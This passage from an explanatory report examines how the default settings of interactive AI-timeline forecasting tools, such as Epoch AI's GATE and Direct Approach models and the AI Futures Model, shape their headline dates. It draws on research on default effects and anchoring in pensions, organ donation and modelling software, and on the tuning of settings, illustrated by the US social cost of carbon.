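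In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub also wanted more attention to the gap between private incentives and the planner's choices, calling it very important and easy to include. But Golub doubted that companies do too little AI research. Firms racing for a monopoly may invest too much, and they don't pay for the risks they impose on everyone else. Modeling the gap realistically could therefore raise or lower investment, which gives Epoch AI some reason not to include it by default.

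Benzell had a more fundamental objection. GATE's planner chooses the economy's saving rate, and none of the add-ons changes that. About a year before the podcast, he had advised Tamay Besiroglu, who coordinated the project, to let users set the rate. The planner's choice leads to first-year AI investment of 24% of world output, when the world's total savings for all purposes are only about 27%. Starting the saving rate near today's level would have limited the jump directly, and users could then have argued about how fast the rate might rise.

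Leaving the add-ons off makes sense in a research paper, where readers can start with the simple model and see what each addition does, but less sense on a public web page, where many visitors will remember only the first result. Potlogea and Ho's own test also weakens their argument, because growth became explosive near full automation even with all three add-ons on. Epoch AI could have opened the playground with them on and still shown its main finding, and the figure for 2027 would probably have been much less startling.

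### The playground now

Epoch AI appears to have taken the playground down. In early December 2026, the web address in the technical paper led to a documentation page with no interactive model. The page still credits the playground's builders, but its introduction no longer mentions the playground. The notice that GATE's results are not Epoch AI's forecasts is still there. In an earlier version of the documentation, Epoch AI invited readers to change the settings and advised them to check strange results by adjusting the inputs slightly, because the program sometimes failed to find the best investment path. Readers of the published figures can no longer make that check on the page.

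Rebuilding the default run from the published inputs would be difficult too, because some have two different published values. The technical paper's table gives the maximum gain in software efficiency as a factor of 10,000, but the explanation below it gives 100,000. Starting investment in software research is $5 billion in one place and $10 billion in another.

A bigger discrepancy concerns the returns to software research. If this number is above 1, growing investment can keep speeding up progress, but if it is below 1, progress slows even as investment grows. Epoch AI lists the default as 1.25 in the documentation and names it among the inputs that matter most. It should follow from two values in the technical paper, 0.14 and 0.32, but dividing the first by the second gives 0.44. The paper seems to calculate the 0.32 before adjusting the other value for the cost of hiring researchers.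 Anyone who wanted to reproduce the 23% would first have to find out which of these inputs the playground used.

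## How much of the answer do the default values decide?

Before Epoch AI switched off the sliders in its Direct Approach model, two groups of researchers replaced some of the default values and published the results. In one test, changing three inputs moved the model's median date for transformative AI from 2036 to 2065.

### Other people's numbers in Epoch AI's model

The new inputs came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts answered questions about possible catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. A few questions were close to inputs of the Direct Approach model. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* (August 2023), Rose Hadshar and the institute replaced Epoch AI's defaults with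 the forecasters' answers.

They could replace three inputs:

| Input | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run** | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| **Yearly algorithmic progress, in powers of ten** | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| **Cost of the largest run at the start** | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |

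Epoch AI's ranges are meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the forecasters' ranges a 90% chance. Algorithmic progress of 0.21 means the computation needed for a given result falls by a factor of about 1.6 every year, while 0.65 means it falls by a factor of about 4.5.

Hadshar left all the other inputs at Epoch AI's values because the tournament had no questions about them. They include the slowdown factor and the length of text an AI must produce without being identified as an AI, which together determine how much computation transformative AI needs. The tournament included a question on the price of computing power, but Hadshar could not use the answers because the model's hardware input covers only the extra gains from specialised chips.

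Even the three replacements were approximate. For example, the forecasts of algorithmic progress were about image recognition. The ranges also run from the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles, so they may not match any single forecaster's ranges.

| Result | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Median arrival of transformative AI** | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
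| **Chance by 2050** | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| **Chance by 2070** | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| **Chance by 2100** | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Growth in spending made the biggest difference, with algorithmic progress close behind, and the starting cost hardly mattered. Growth compounds, so after 20 years at 34%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, spending is about 350 times as high as at the start. At 11%, the top of the superforecasters' range, it is eight times as high. Starting at $35 million instead of $60 million is a one-time reduction by a factor of 1.7, which Epoch AI's default growth rates make up in less than two years.

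The three sets of inputs produce more similar results for the distant future. The gap between the Epoch AI and superforecaster results falls from 32 percentage points in 2050 to 14 in 2100. All three runs use the same estimate of how much computation is needed, and slower growth mostly delays the date when developers can afford it.

The substitution had a large effect on the result, but on spending growth it moved the model further from what happened. The superforecasters finished in October 2022, before the research behind Epoch AI's defaults came out, and some of them argued that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they made it. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the actual growth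 in spending at about 2.5-fold a year, or 150%, which is above even Epoch AI's range.

### A run with your own inputs may not be your own forecast

In a survey after the tournament, the forecasters also gave their chances of transformative AI by 2070 directly. The superforecasters' answer was 3.75%, while the model with their inputs gave 53%. For the experts, the figures were 16% and 65%. (One passage of the study gives the model's results as 35% and 46%, which would still leave a wide gap.)

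The survey and the model covered slightly different groups of people, but this explains almost none of the difference between their results. When Hadshar used inputs only from forecasters who had answered the survey, the model gave about 54% and 64%.

Differences in definition explain a little more of the gap. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The model calculates when developers could afford to train a sufficiently capable AI, and someone might expect such an AI without expecting such growth. The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25%. Using the AGI answers instead closes about 9 points of a 49-point gap in each group.

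The forecasters were also inconsistent. Superforecasters gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Experts gave 16% for 2070 and 10% for 2100. The experts who took the survey had given a median of 16.9% for 2100 during the tournament itself, so their answers depended partly on when and how they were asked. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The forecasters' direct answers are therefore an unreliable record of their beliefs, but the inconsistencies are far smaller than 49 points.

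Most of the gap probably comes from the inputs that Hadshar could not replace and from the structure of the model. Those inputs alone could explain much of it. When Convergence Analysis assumed that human judges are only two to five times slower than perfect reasoners at spotting a machine's writing, the median moved to 2076, even with Epoch AI's fast growth rates. With the superforecasters' slow growth rates, the median would presumably have been much later.

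The model's structure matters because it assumes that AI is transformative once its scientific writing can pass for an expert's. No slider lets users reject this assumption, and Hadshar thought the forecasters were unlikely to accept the model's assumptions. GATE's optional add-ons did let users change some of its structure, but only in ways Epoch AI had programmed.

Someone who changes three sliders and leaves the rest therefore gets a result that combines their own views with Epoch AI's. Calling it "the superforecasters' forecast" would be as misleading as calling the default run Epoch AI's forecast. Hadshar warned against reading it that way.

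### Changing one parameter at a time

The usual way to find out which defaults matter is one-at-a-time sensitivity testing. The tester starts from the default run, changes a single parameter, records how far the result moves, and puts the parameter back before trying the next one. Convergence Analysis did this with the two most uncertain inputs of the Direct Approach model, starting from a default median that was by then 2033:

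| Change to the defaults | Median arrival of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| **None** | 2033 |
| **Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433** | 2039 |
| **Slowdown factor of 2 to 5** | 2076 |
| **AI must pass for human over ten times as much text** | 2057 |

Convergence Analysis did not consider any of these values wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction had much less effect. The earliest median it could get was 2025, because the model by default rules out any level of computation that developers have already reached without producing transformative AI. A test that tried only lower requirements would have made the model look quite stable.

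The page also stalled when users entered values too far from the defaults, and it didn't let them edit the formula relating an AI's performance to its size and training data. To correct that formula, Convergence Analysis had to change Epoch AI's published code, where the correction moved the median from 2054 to 2044. The code's original median was later than the website's because the code used somewhat different assumptions, so the ten-year shift is only a rough guide to how the same correction would have changed the website's forecast.

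A bigger weakness of testing one parameter at a time is that parameters interact, so the default value of one affects how important another looks. In the invented example from the first section, the largest training run has to grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32, and it grows by a factor *g* each year. If the requirement is 100 times lower, training runs reach it 2 / log₁₀(*g*) years sooner, which is 6.6 years if *g* is 2, 3.3 years if *g* is 4, and 2 years if *g* is 10. A tester who leaves *g* at its default of 4 will report a difference of 3.3 years, which is correct only for that value of *g*.

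The AI Futures Model's page gives the most prominence to the five parameters that mattered most in a basic sensitivity test and puts others in an advanced section, so the test can affect which sliders people notice. A parameter that matters only when another one is far from its default could easily end up in the advanced section. Epoch AI published a similar ranking of parameters for the Full Takeoff Model but called the analysis superficial.

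### Defaults that go out of date

With Tom Davidson's 2023 settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of around 2040 for AGI, which Davidson defined in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By early 2025 some of those settings were plainly too low. *Takeoff speeds update* changed two parts of the model, first separately and then together:

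| Inputs changed | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| **None** | around 2040 |
| **Faster growth in computing power and algorithms** | late 2034 |
| **Less computation needed for AGI** | 2032 |
| **Both** | late 2028 |

Made separately, the changes save about five and eight years. If the effects added up, making both changes would give 2027. The model gave late 2028 because, as in the invented example, a lower requirement saves less time when computing power is growing faster.

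The first change replaces outdated data. Epoch AI had measured faster growth than Davidson assumed, and anyone updating the model would have had to use the new figures. The second change depends instead on a judgement that AI systems in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Working forward from that estimate cuts the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. The update calls this the more debatable of the two changes.

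The amount of computation that Davidson assumed AGI would need was uncertain from the start, and the forecast depended heavily on it. Besides the main simulation, Epoch AI's website had an "aggressive" one that differed only in assuming that AGI needed less computation. According to a comment under *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, the aggressive simulation's median date for full automation was 2033.7, which is about six years earlier than the date in the playground.

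The update's headline date of around 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, and the central one gives 2027 or 2028. AI Futures reported in December 2025 that new data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the Direct Approach model are both now out of date. A writer who says that Davidson's model "predicts AGI in 2040" is reporting what its equations gave with growth rates from before the boom in AI spending.

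Newer models go out of date faster. The AI Futures Model's August settings, for example, lasted less than three months. Updating the values may not be enough to fix this. When Lifland and colleagues tried to explain why the model failed to anticipate the November speed-up, they considered changes to both the parameters and the equations, but could not reach a strong conclusion about which was at fault.

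### When the default is the shape of a trend

Some defaults are hard to update because no data settles them. In the AI Futures Model, one parameter decides whether each doubling of an AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) takes as much progress as the last one or less. Kokotajlo prefers to assume it takes less, on theoretical grounds. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to reach infinity at some point.

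As a check in December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced this trend with a plain exponential, which moved the predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, roughly the recent pace, the date moved back to 2030.

Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should have stayed the same. Believing in a different trend means interpreting time horizons differently, and that could change how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If the next doubling takes *d* months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction *s*, then *n* doublings take

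*d* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*) / *s* months.

Suppose *d* is 5.5 months. With a plain exponential, 12 doublings take 66 months and 24 take 132. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, 12 take 39 months and 24 take 51. Requiring 24 doublings instead of 12 therefore adds five and a half years with the plain exponential, but less than one year with the shrinking doubling times. A user who changes the trend and keeps the old requirement may be combining two settings that nobody would choose together.

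The parameter can have an even larger effect than Kokotajlo's check suggests. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this one parameter, out of 33 in the AI Futures Model, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value. Lifland and colleagues expect the shape of the trend to matter much less for coding uplift, their default method since August.

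Kwa built an eight-parameter model that does not use time horizons, and tested it in a way that depends less on defaults. For each value of the parameter being tested, the model draws all the others at random from their ranges and reports the median date. Because that median covers many settings of the other parameters, no single default determines how important a parameter looks.

The two of the eight parameters that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate a larger share of research. The balance between human labour and computing power had little effect, because the model assumes that both grow quickly.

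This method still shows the effect of only one parameter at a time. METR found that the median date for 99% automation stays before 2036 unless going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency, which is near the slow end of Kwa's range. Making software improvements much harder to find moved the median only to 2034. On these figures, very slow automation is enough by itself to push the date past 2036, although Kwa concluded that this would need high values of both parameters. Two moderately high values might also be enough together, but Kwa would have had to change both at once to find out.

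## Why do people keep the values they are given?

When Hadshar replaced three inputs of the Direct Approach model, its median date moved by 29 years. The forecast a visitor gets from such a tool therefore depends heavily on how many of its values they leave alone. People end up with an option more often when someone else has preselected it. Economists and psychologists call this the default effect, and have studied it for decades in pension plans, organ-donor registers and shops.

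### Pensions and organ donors

In the 1990s, American employees usually had to sign up if they wanted a workplace pension. In April 1998, one large company began to enrol new staff automatically and let them opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that about 86% of people hired in the year after the change were saving, against 49% of those hired in the year before.

For people who expressed no preference, the company also set a savings rate of 3% of pay and chose a low-risk money market fund. Many automatically enrolled employees kept both, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. This second finding is the closer parallel to a forecasting tool, because it concerns which settings people use and not just whether they take part.

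The best-known figures on defaults concern organ donation. In some European countries people become donors only if they register, and in others they count as donors unless they object. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared the two systems in 2003. Where people had to register, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had agreed to donate. Where they had to object, between 86% (Sweden) and almost 100% (Austria) counted as having agreed. The Dutch consent rate had not changed even after the authorities sent out more than 12 million letters in a country of about 16 million people.

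Countries differ in many ways besides their donor laws, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. They asked one group to imagine moving to a state where residents were not donors by default, and 42% chose to become donors. A second group imagined a state where residents were donors by default, and 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% chose to be donors. Switching took one mouse click, so paperwork can't explain the difference.

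Registered consent does not always lead to a donation, however. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on consent that nobody actively gave. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries, a 16% difference that is far smaller than the gap in consent. Another team, using a wider set of countries, estimated a 56% difference.

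Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where surgeons recovered organs from medically suitable people 32 to 44 percentage points more often when those people had registered as donors. But they had signed up themselves, whereas under an opt-out law a family learns only that their relative never objected. *Does changing defaults save lives?*, a 2019 review, concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and that hospitals also need the staff and equipment to recover organs. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) has since examined whether opt-out policies displace other donations.

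Austria's 99.98% consent rate for organ donation includes people who have never thought about donating and are counted as consenting by default. Reading it as the share of Austrians who want to be donors is much like reading a model's default run as someone's considered forecast, because both mistake an unchanged default for an opinion.

### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 sets of results from experiments and field studies, covering 73,675 people. Each compared a choice where people had to opt in with the same choice where they had to opt out. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

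The effect varied widely between studies. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive and ten were not clearly different from zero. In the other two, preselecting an option made people less likely to take it. The confidence interval for the average, 0.53 to 0.83, implies a standard error of about 0.077. Multiplying that by the square root of 58 gives a rough standard deviation of 0.6 between studies. If the true effects followed a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between about −0.5 and 1.8, so someone who builds a web page with default values can't look up how strongly those values will affect its visitors.

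Researchers also disagree about whether the published average can be trusted. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that removes no options and barely changes the incentives for choosing each one. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results on nudges of all kinds and found an average effect of 0.43, along with moderate publication bias, meaning that favourable results were more likely to be published than unfavourable ones.

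Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and judged the bias severe. They ran several models of how unfavourable results might have gone missing and gave the most weight to those that fitted the data best. The first row of the table comes from Jachimowicz and colleagues and the rest from Maier and colleagues, with all figures in standard deviations.

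| Type of study | Average effect before correction | Average effect after correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Defaults only** | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| **All nudges** | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| **Nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults** | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| **Nudges that give information** | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| **Nudges that help people follow through** | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Jachimowicz and colleagues corrected the estimate for defaults with a simpler method, which fills in gaps in the scatter of results. The gap was among the large effects, so the correction raised the estimate. Large effects may be missing because few researchers publish another confirmation of something everyone believes. Jachimowicz and colleagues warned that a related test they ran can mislead when results vary as much as these do.

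Maier and colleagues did not analyse defaults separately. The corrected effect for the category that contains them could be anything from zero to 0.43, and the data were about as likely with no average effect as with one. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an average effect as without one. On this evidence, defaults may well work, but their typical effect could be far smaller than 27 percentage points.

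In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections on the data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title, but they cited only the 2019 paper by Jachimowicz and colleagues for it, so the exception adds no independent support.

Another well-known comparison, *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), leaves out changes of default. It draws on every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. These teams had tried changing a default in only one trial, because the rules they worked under largely prevented such changes. In 126 trials of other nudges, covering 23 million people, a nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 in trials published in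 academic journals. The typical academic study had 484 people in each nudged group, while the typical government trial had about 10,000. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a small study with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

The comparison still matters for defaults because research on them is subject to the same pressures to publish. Most of that research also came from academics, and nobody has an equally complete set of large government trials to check it against.

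Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute. Tim Kaiser and colleagues pooled 269 meta-analyses of attempts to change behaviour, including incentives and nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, according to the abstract in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025). *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-control, describes another study that combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges. One correction left that study's average effect almost unchanged at 0.29, and another cut it to 0.004. The category that includes defaults had the largest average effect, at 0.40, but the difference from the other categories was not statistically reliable.

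Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the corrected averages have misled people. About 91% of the published results are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so if the centre is near zero, there must be many unpublished negative effects. The same results could arise if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, the positive effects average 0.26. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls both the raw and the corrected averages meaningless because they combine studies of things that can't be compared.

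There are still few separate estimates for defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) gives an estimate of 0.58 from only 14 results, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people took longer to decide. If that carries over to forecasting tools, defaults would affect a reporter on a deadline more than a researcher who spends an afternoon with the sliders.

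### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people keep defaults, and each suggests different behavior on a page with dozens of technical inputs.

Changing a default takes effort. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Changing a value on a forecasting page takes very little physical effort, but working out a better one can take days. A visitor who suspects that a doubling time of 5 months is too short needs to know what is doubling and how it was measured.

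If people keep values because changing them takes effort, we would expect visitors to change the few inputs they understand and keep the rest. Suppose a hypothetical tool has 33 parameters, the number in the AI Futures Model when METR's Thomas Kwa reviewed it, and each visitor has an independent 10% chance of changing each one. Only about 3% of visitors (0.9^33) would leave every value alone. The makers could truthfully announce that 97% of visitors had changed the settings, even though the average visitor had kept about 30 of the 33 values.

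Implied endorsement is the inference that whoever set a default recommends it. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. People asked to choose a default tended to pick one that matched their own attitude, and people who saw only the default inferred from it what the policymaker thought they should do. Madrian and Shea similarly suspected that some employees in the pension plan treated the default fund as investment advice.

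If this explanation is right, the effect should be strong in AI forecasting tools, because specialists choose the values and few visitors can judge them. Hardly anyone has a view, for example, on how much longer a human judge needs than a perfect reasoner to spot a machine's writing. The inference is also partly right, since the AI Futures Model's defaults were one author's medians. A visitor to GATE could reasonably have taken most of the inputs as the best numbers Epoch AI could find, but would have been wrong to think that Epoch AI believed the 23% growth they produced together.

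Endorsement also depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. A reader who thinks a group of forecasters is alarmist may move the sliders or ignore the page, while one who admires the group may leave the settings alone.

The remaining explanation is that people treat the default as a reference point and give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. Jachimowicz and colleagues call this endowment and mention an experiment in which simply labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive.

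Visitors to a forecasting page may feel that they need a reason to change a value but not to keep it. They can also use the default as the standard for describing their own views. A visitor who changes the doubling time from 5 months to 7 gets a later date, and may call that assumption "pessimistic" when it is only slower than one author's. Loss aversion seems a poor explanation for keeping the default, because a visitor loses nothing by moving a slider.

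To compare the three explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how much each study's design was likely to involve each one. Endorsement was scored from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with a default effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. The full two-point difference would correspond to 0.64 standard deviations, almost as much as the average effect. Defaults that looked like the status quo had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger, although that result weakened under a stricter test. Effort made no detectable difference.

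These scores are the raters' guesses about what participants were thinking, and they left most of the variation between studies unexplained. The result for effort is especially weak because hardly any of the studies deliberately varied how hard it was to switch from the default. Effort may still matter on a page with 33 technical inputs.

Defaults also had larger effects when people were buying things and smaller ones when the choice concerned the environment. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculated that this is because people hold weaker preferences about products. If so, defaults should have especially large effects on inputs about which most visitors have no opinion. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites related evidence that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours.

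### Anchoring

A default can influence people even when they change it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. They had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. This tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen is called anchoring.

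The finding has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found large effects. Expertise does not reliably protect people from the effect. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents and students different asking prices for the same house, and both groups valued it more highly when the asking price was higher.

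If anchoring affects users of a forecasting tool, visitors who change a default value will move it too little. In the AI Futures Project's simplified formula, the wait for an Automated Coder is about 4.25 doublings with Kokotajlo's medians. Someone who would have guessed a doubling time of 8 months without seeing the page would get a wait of 34 months. If the default of 5 months pulls that guess down to 6, the wait is about 25 months, and the visitor will still regard the answer as their own. The date on the opening chart can also act as an anchor, even for people who reject the model.

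Staying close to a default can be sensible, though. Suppose a visitor's guess typically misses by three times as much as the expert's, and their errors are independent. The best weighted average then gives the visitor's guess a weight of 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%. If the visitor guesses 8 months and the expert 5, that average is 5.3 months, so the visitor should barely move the slider. People influenced by the wheel of fortune showed a bias because its number carried no information. An expert's default usually carries some, so it is impossible to tell from small adjustments alone whether visitors are anchoring or sensibly deferring.

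### What users of other models do

Some of the best evidence on defaults in modelling software comes from ecology. Many ecologists use MaxEnt, a free program that maps where a species could live, based on recorded sightings and maps of conditions such as rainfall. One setting controls which shapes of curve can link a condition to the species' presence, and another penalises complicated curves. MaxEnt sets both automatically.

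Morales, Fernández and Baca-González (2017), in *MaxEnt's parameter configuration and small samples*, reviewed 244 articles published between 2013 and 2015. Earlier research had warned that MaxEnt's default settings could produce poor maps, particularly for species with few sightings. Even so, only 16% of the articles tested alternatives for one of the two settings, 6.9% for the other, and 3.7% for both together. For 20 articles, the reviewers compared the default map with the one from the best settings they could find. The maps differed considerably in how much land they marked as suitable, and where.

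These users were scientists publishing under their own names, so casual use probably doesn't explain the habit. But the review could count only the checks that authors reported, and it did not measure a default effect, which would require giving different users different defaults and seeing whether their choices changed to match. MaxEnt's developers had also tuned the default values on 226 species from six regions, so an ecologist with many sightings had some reason to keep them.

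Business forecasters often change the values their software gives them. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a pharmaceutical company over 15 years. Its managers believed they used their statistical software extensively, but they overrode its calculations for most of their forecasts. The overrides took a lot of work and often made the forecasts less accurate.

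*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), an earlier study of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that managers were too optimistic.

Managers know their products, and people expect them to contribute at company meetings. Neither is true of a first-time visitor to an AI forecasting page. The managers also changed the output rather than the settings, which is closer to what Lifland did when adding a year and a half to the model's date. The two bodies of research suggest that people who have their own knowledge will readily overrule a model's answer, but that even specialists may leave its technical settings alone.

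No usage data appears to be public for any of the four AI forecasting tools, including how many visitors move a slider, which sliders they move, or how far. The published accounts of changed settings come from people who set out to examine a model, such as Hadshar, Convergence Analysis and the hosts of Justified Posteriors, and they are hardly typical users. The AI Futures Project created a natural experiment in January 2026, when it replaced Lifland's defaults with Kokotajlo's. If it kept records of the values that visitors entered before and after the change, it could check whether those values moved toward Kokotajlo's.

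### Quoting a default is different from keeping one

The people in these experiments were choosing for themselves, and an employee who keeps a 3% savings rate lives with the consequences. A journalist who quotes a default run, however, is usually reporting what the model or its makers predict, and may have no opinion about the inputs.

When reporters want to quote a project's forecast, it is sensible to leave the sliders alone. A reporter who changed the doubling time and then wrote "the AI Futures Project predicts 2033" would be making up a forecast. The default run is also the only result that an editor or reader can find by opening the same page without a list of settings. Reporters therefore have good reasons to quote it that have nothing to do with laziness or anchoring, and the 27-point average from the experiments can't be used to estimate how often they will.

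Of the causes studied in those experiments, implied endorsement applies most directly to quotation. A reporter who sees a number on a group's website infers that the group believes it. Effort also matters, because finding out whose values the page uses, and whether that person believes the result, takes longer than copying the date. Even a reporter who uses the sliders correctly can misattribute the forecast.

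## How can settings be chosen to produce a wanted forecast?

Someone who wants a particular date from an interactive model can move the sliders until the page shows it, then publish that date as the model's prediction. In a tuned run, someone has picked the settings for the result they give. No input has to be false, because several slightly favourable values can combine into a very favourable answer.

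### Three reasonable values and an extreme result

Suppose an invented model estimates the wait for an AI milestone from three inputs. The gap is how much more effective compute the milestone needs than developers have today. Better hardware and better algorithms each close part of the gap every year. All three are in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so

years = gap / (hardware growth + algorithmic growth).

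Experts disagree about each input. Some put the gap at 4, others at 6 or 8. Estimates of hardware growth are 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 a year, and estimates of algorithmic growth are 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

| | Gap | Hardware growth | Algorithmic growth | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fastest run** | 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| **Middle run** | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| **Slowest run** | 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 16 |

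Each value is defensible on its own. Epoch AI's default range for algorithmic progress in the Direct Approach model ran from 0.21 to 0.65, so few readers would object to 0.2 or 0.6. Someone arguing for short timelines could successfully defend each input of the 3.1-year run separately.

Setting all three inputs to their fastest values is much harder to defend than setting just one that way. If each input's fastest and slowest values both have a 20% chance of being right, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fastest values are right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance is the same for the three slowest values.

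The inputs may not be independent. An investment boom could speed up both hardware and algorithms. If all three inputs always moved together, the fastest run would have a 20% chance. Anyone who presents that run as likely therefore needs a reason to think the fast values would occur together, as well as a reason for each value.

A user can tune a model to produce a wanted forecast without setting any input to the end of its range. In a model that multiplies ten inputs, raising each one by 10% multiplies the result by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, and no single change would attract attention.

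### The social cost of carbon

The best-documented case of official figures changing with their settings is the US government's social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Federal agencies use it to compare the costs and benefits of rules on cars, power stations and appliances. They began doing so regularly after 2008, when an appeals court told the government that the value was "certainly not zero". At first each agency made its own estimate, and these ranged from $0 to $159 a tonne, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on common figures.

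The estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide depends heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which a future cost shrinks for each year of delay. At 2%, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as about $1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so much of the harm from a tonne emitted now will come late enough for these differences to matter.

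The table gives the official figures for a tonne emitted in 2020. The first Trump administration's are in 2018 dollars and the rest are in 2020 dollars, which makes a difference of only 2% or 3%.

| | Damage counted | Discount rates | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obama administration, 2016** | Worldwide | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | 14, 51, 76 |
| **First Trump administration** | United States only | 7%, 3% | 1, 7 |
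| **Biden administration, 2021** | Worldwide | 5%, 3%, 2.5% | 14, 51, 76 |
| **Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023** | Worldwide | 2.5%, 2%, 1.5% | 120, 190, 340 |
| **Second Trump administration, 2025** | No official figure | | |

The first Trump administration used the same economic models as its predecessor but changed two settings. GAO found that, at a 3% rate, counting only damage within the United States cut the cost from $50 to $7. Raising the rate to 7% then cut it to $1.

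The Biden administration reversed both changes within weeks of taking office. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases restored the 2016 figures, adjusted for inflation, as a stopgap (*Technical Support Document*, 2021).

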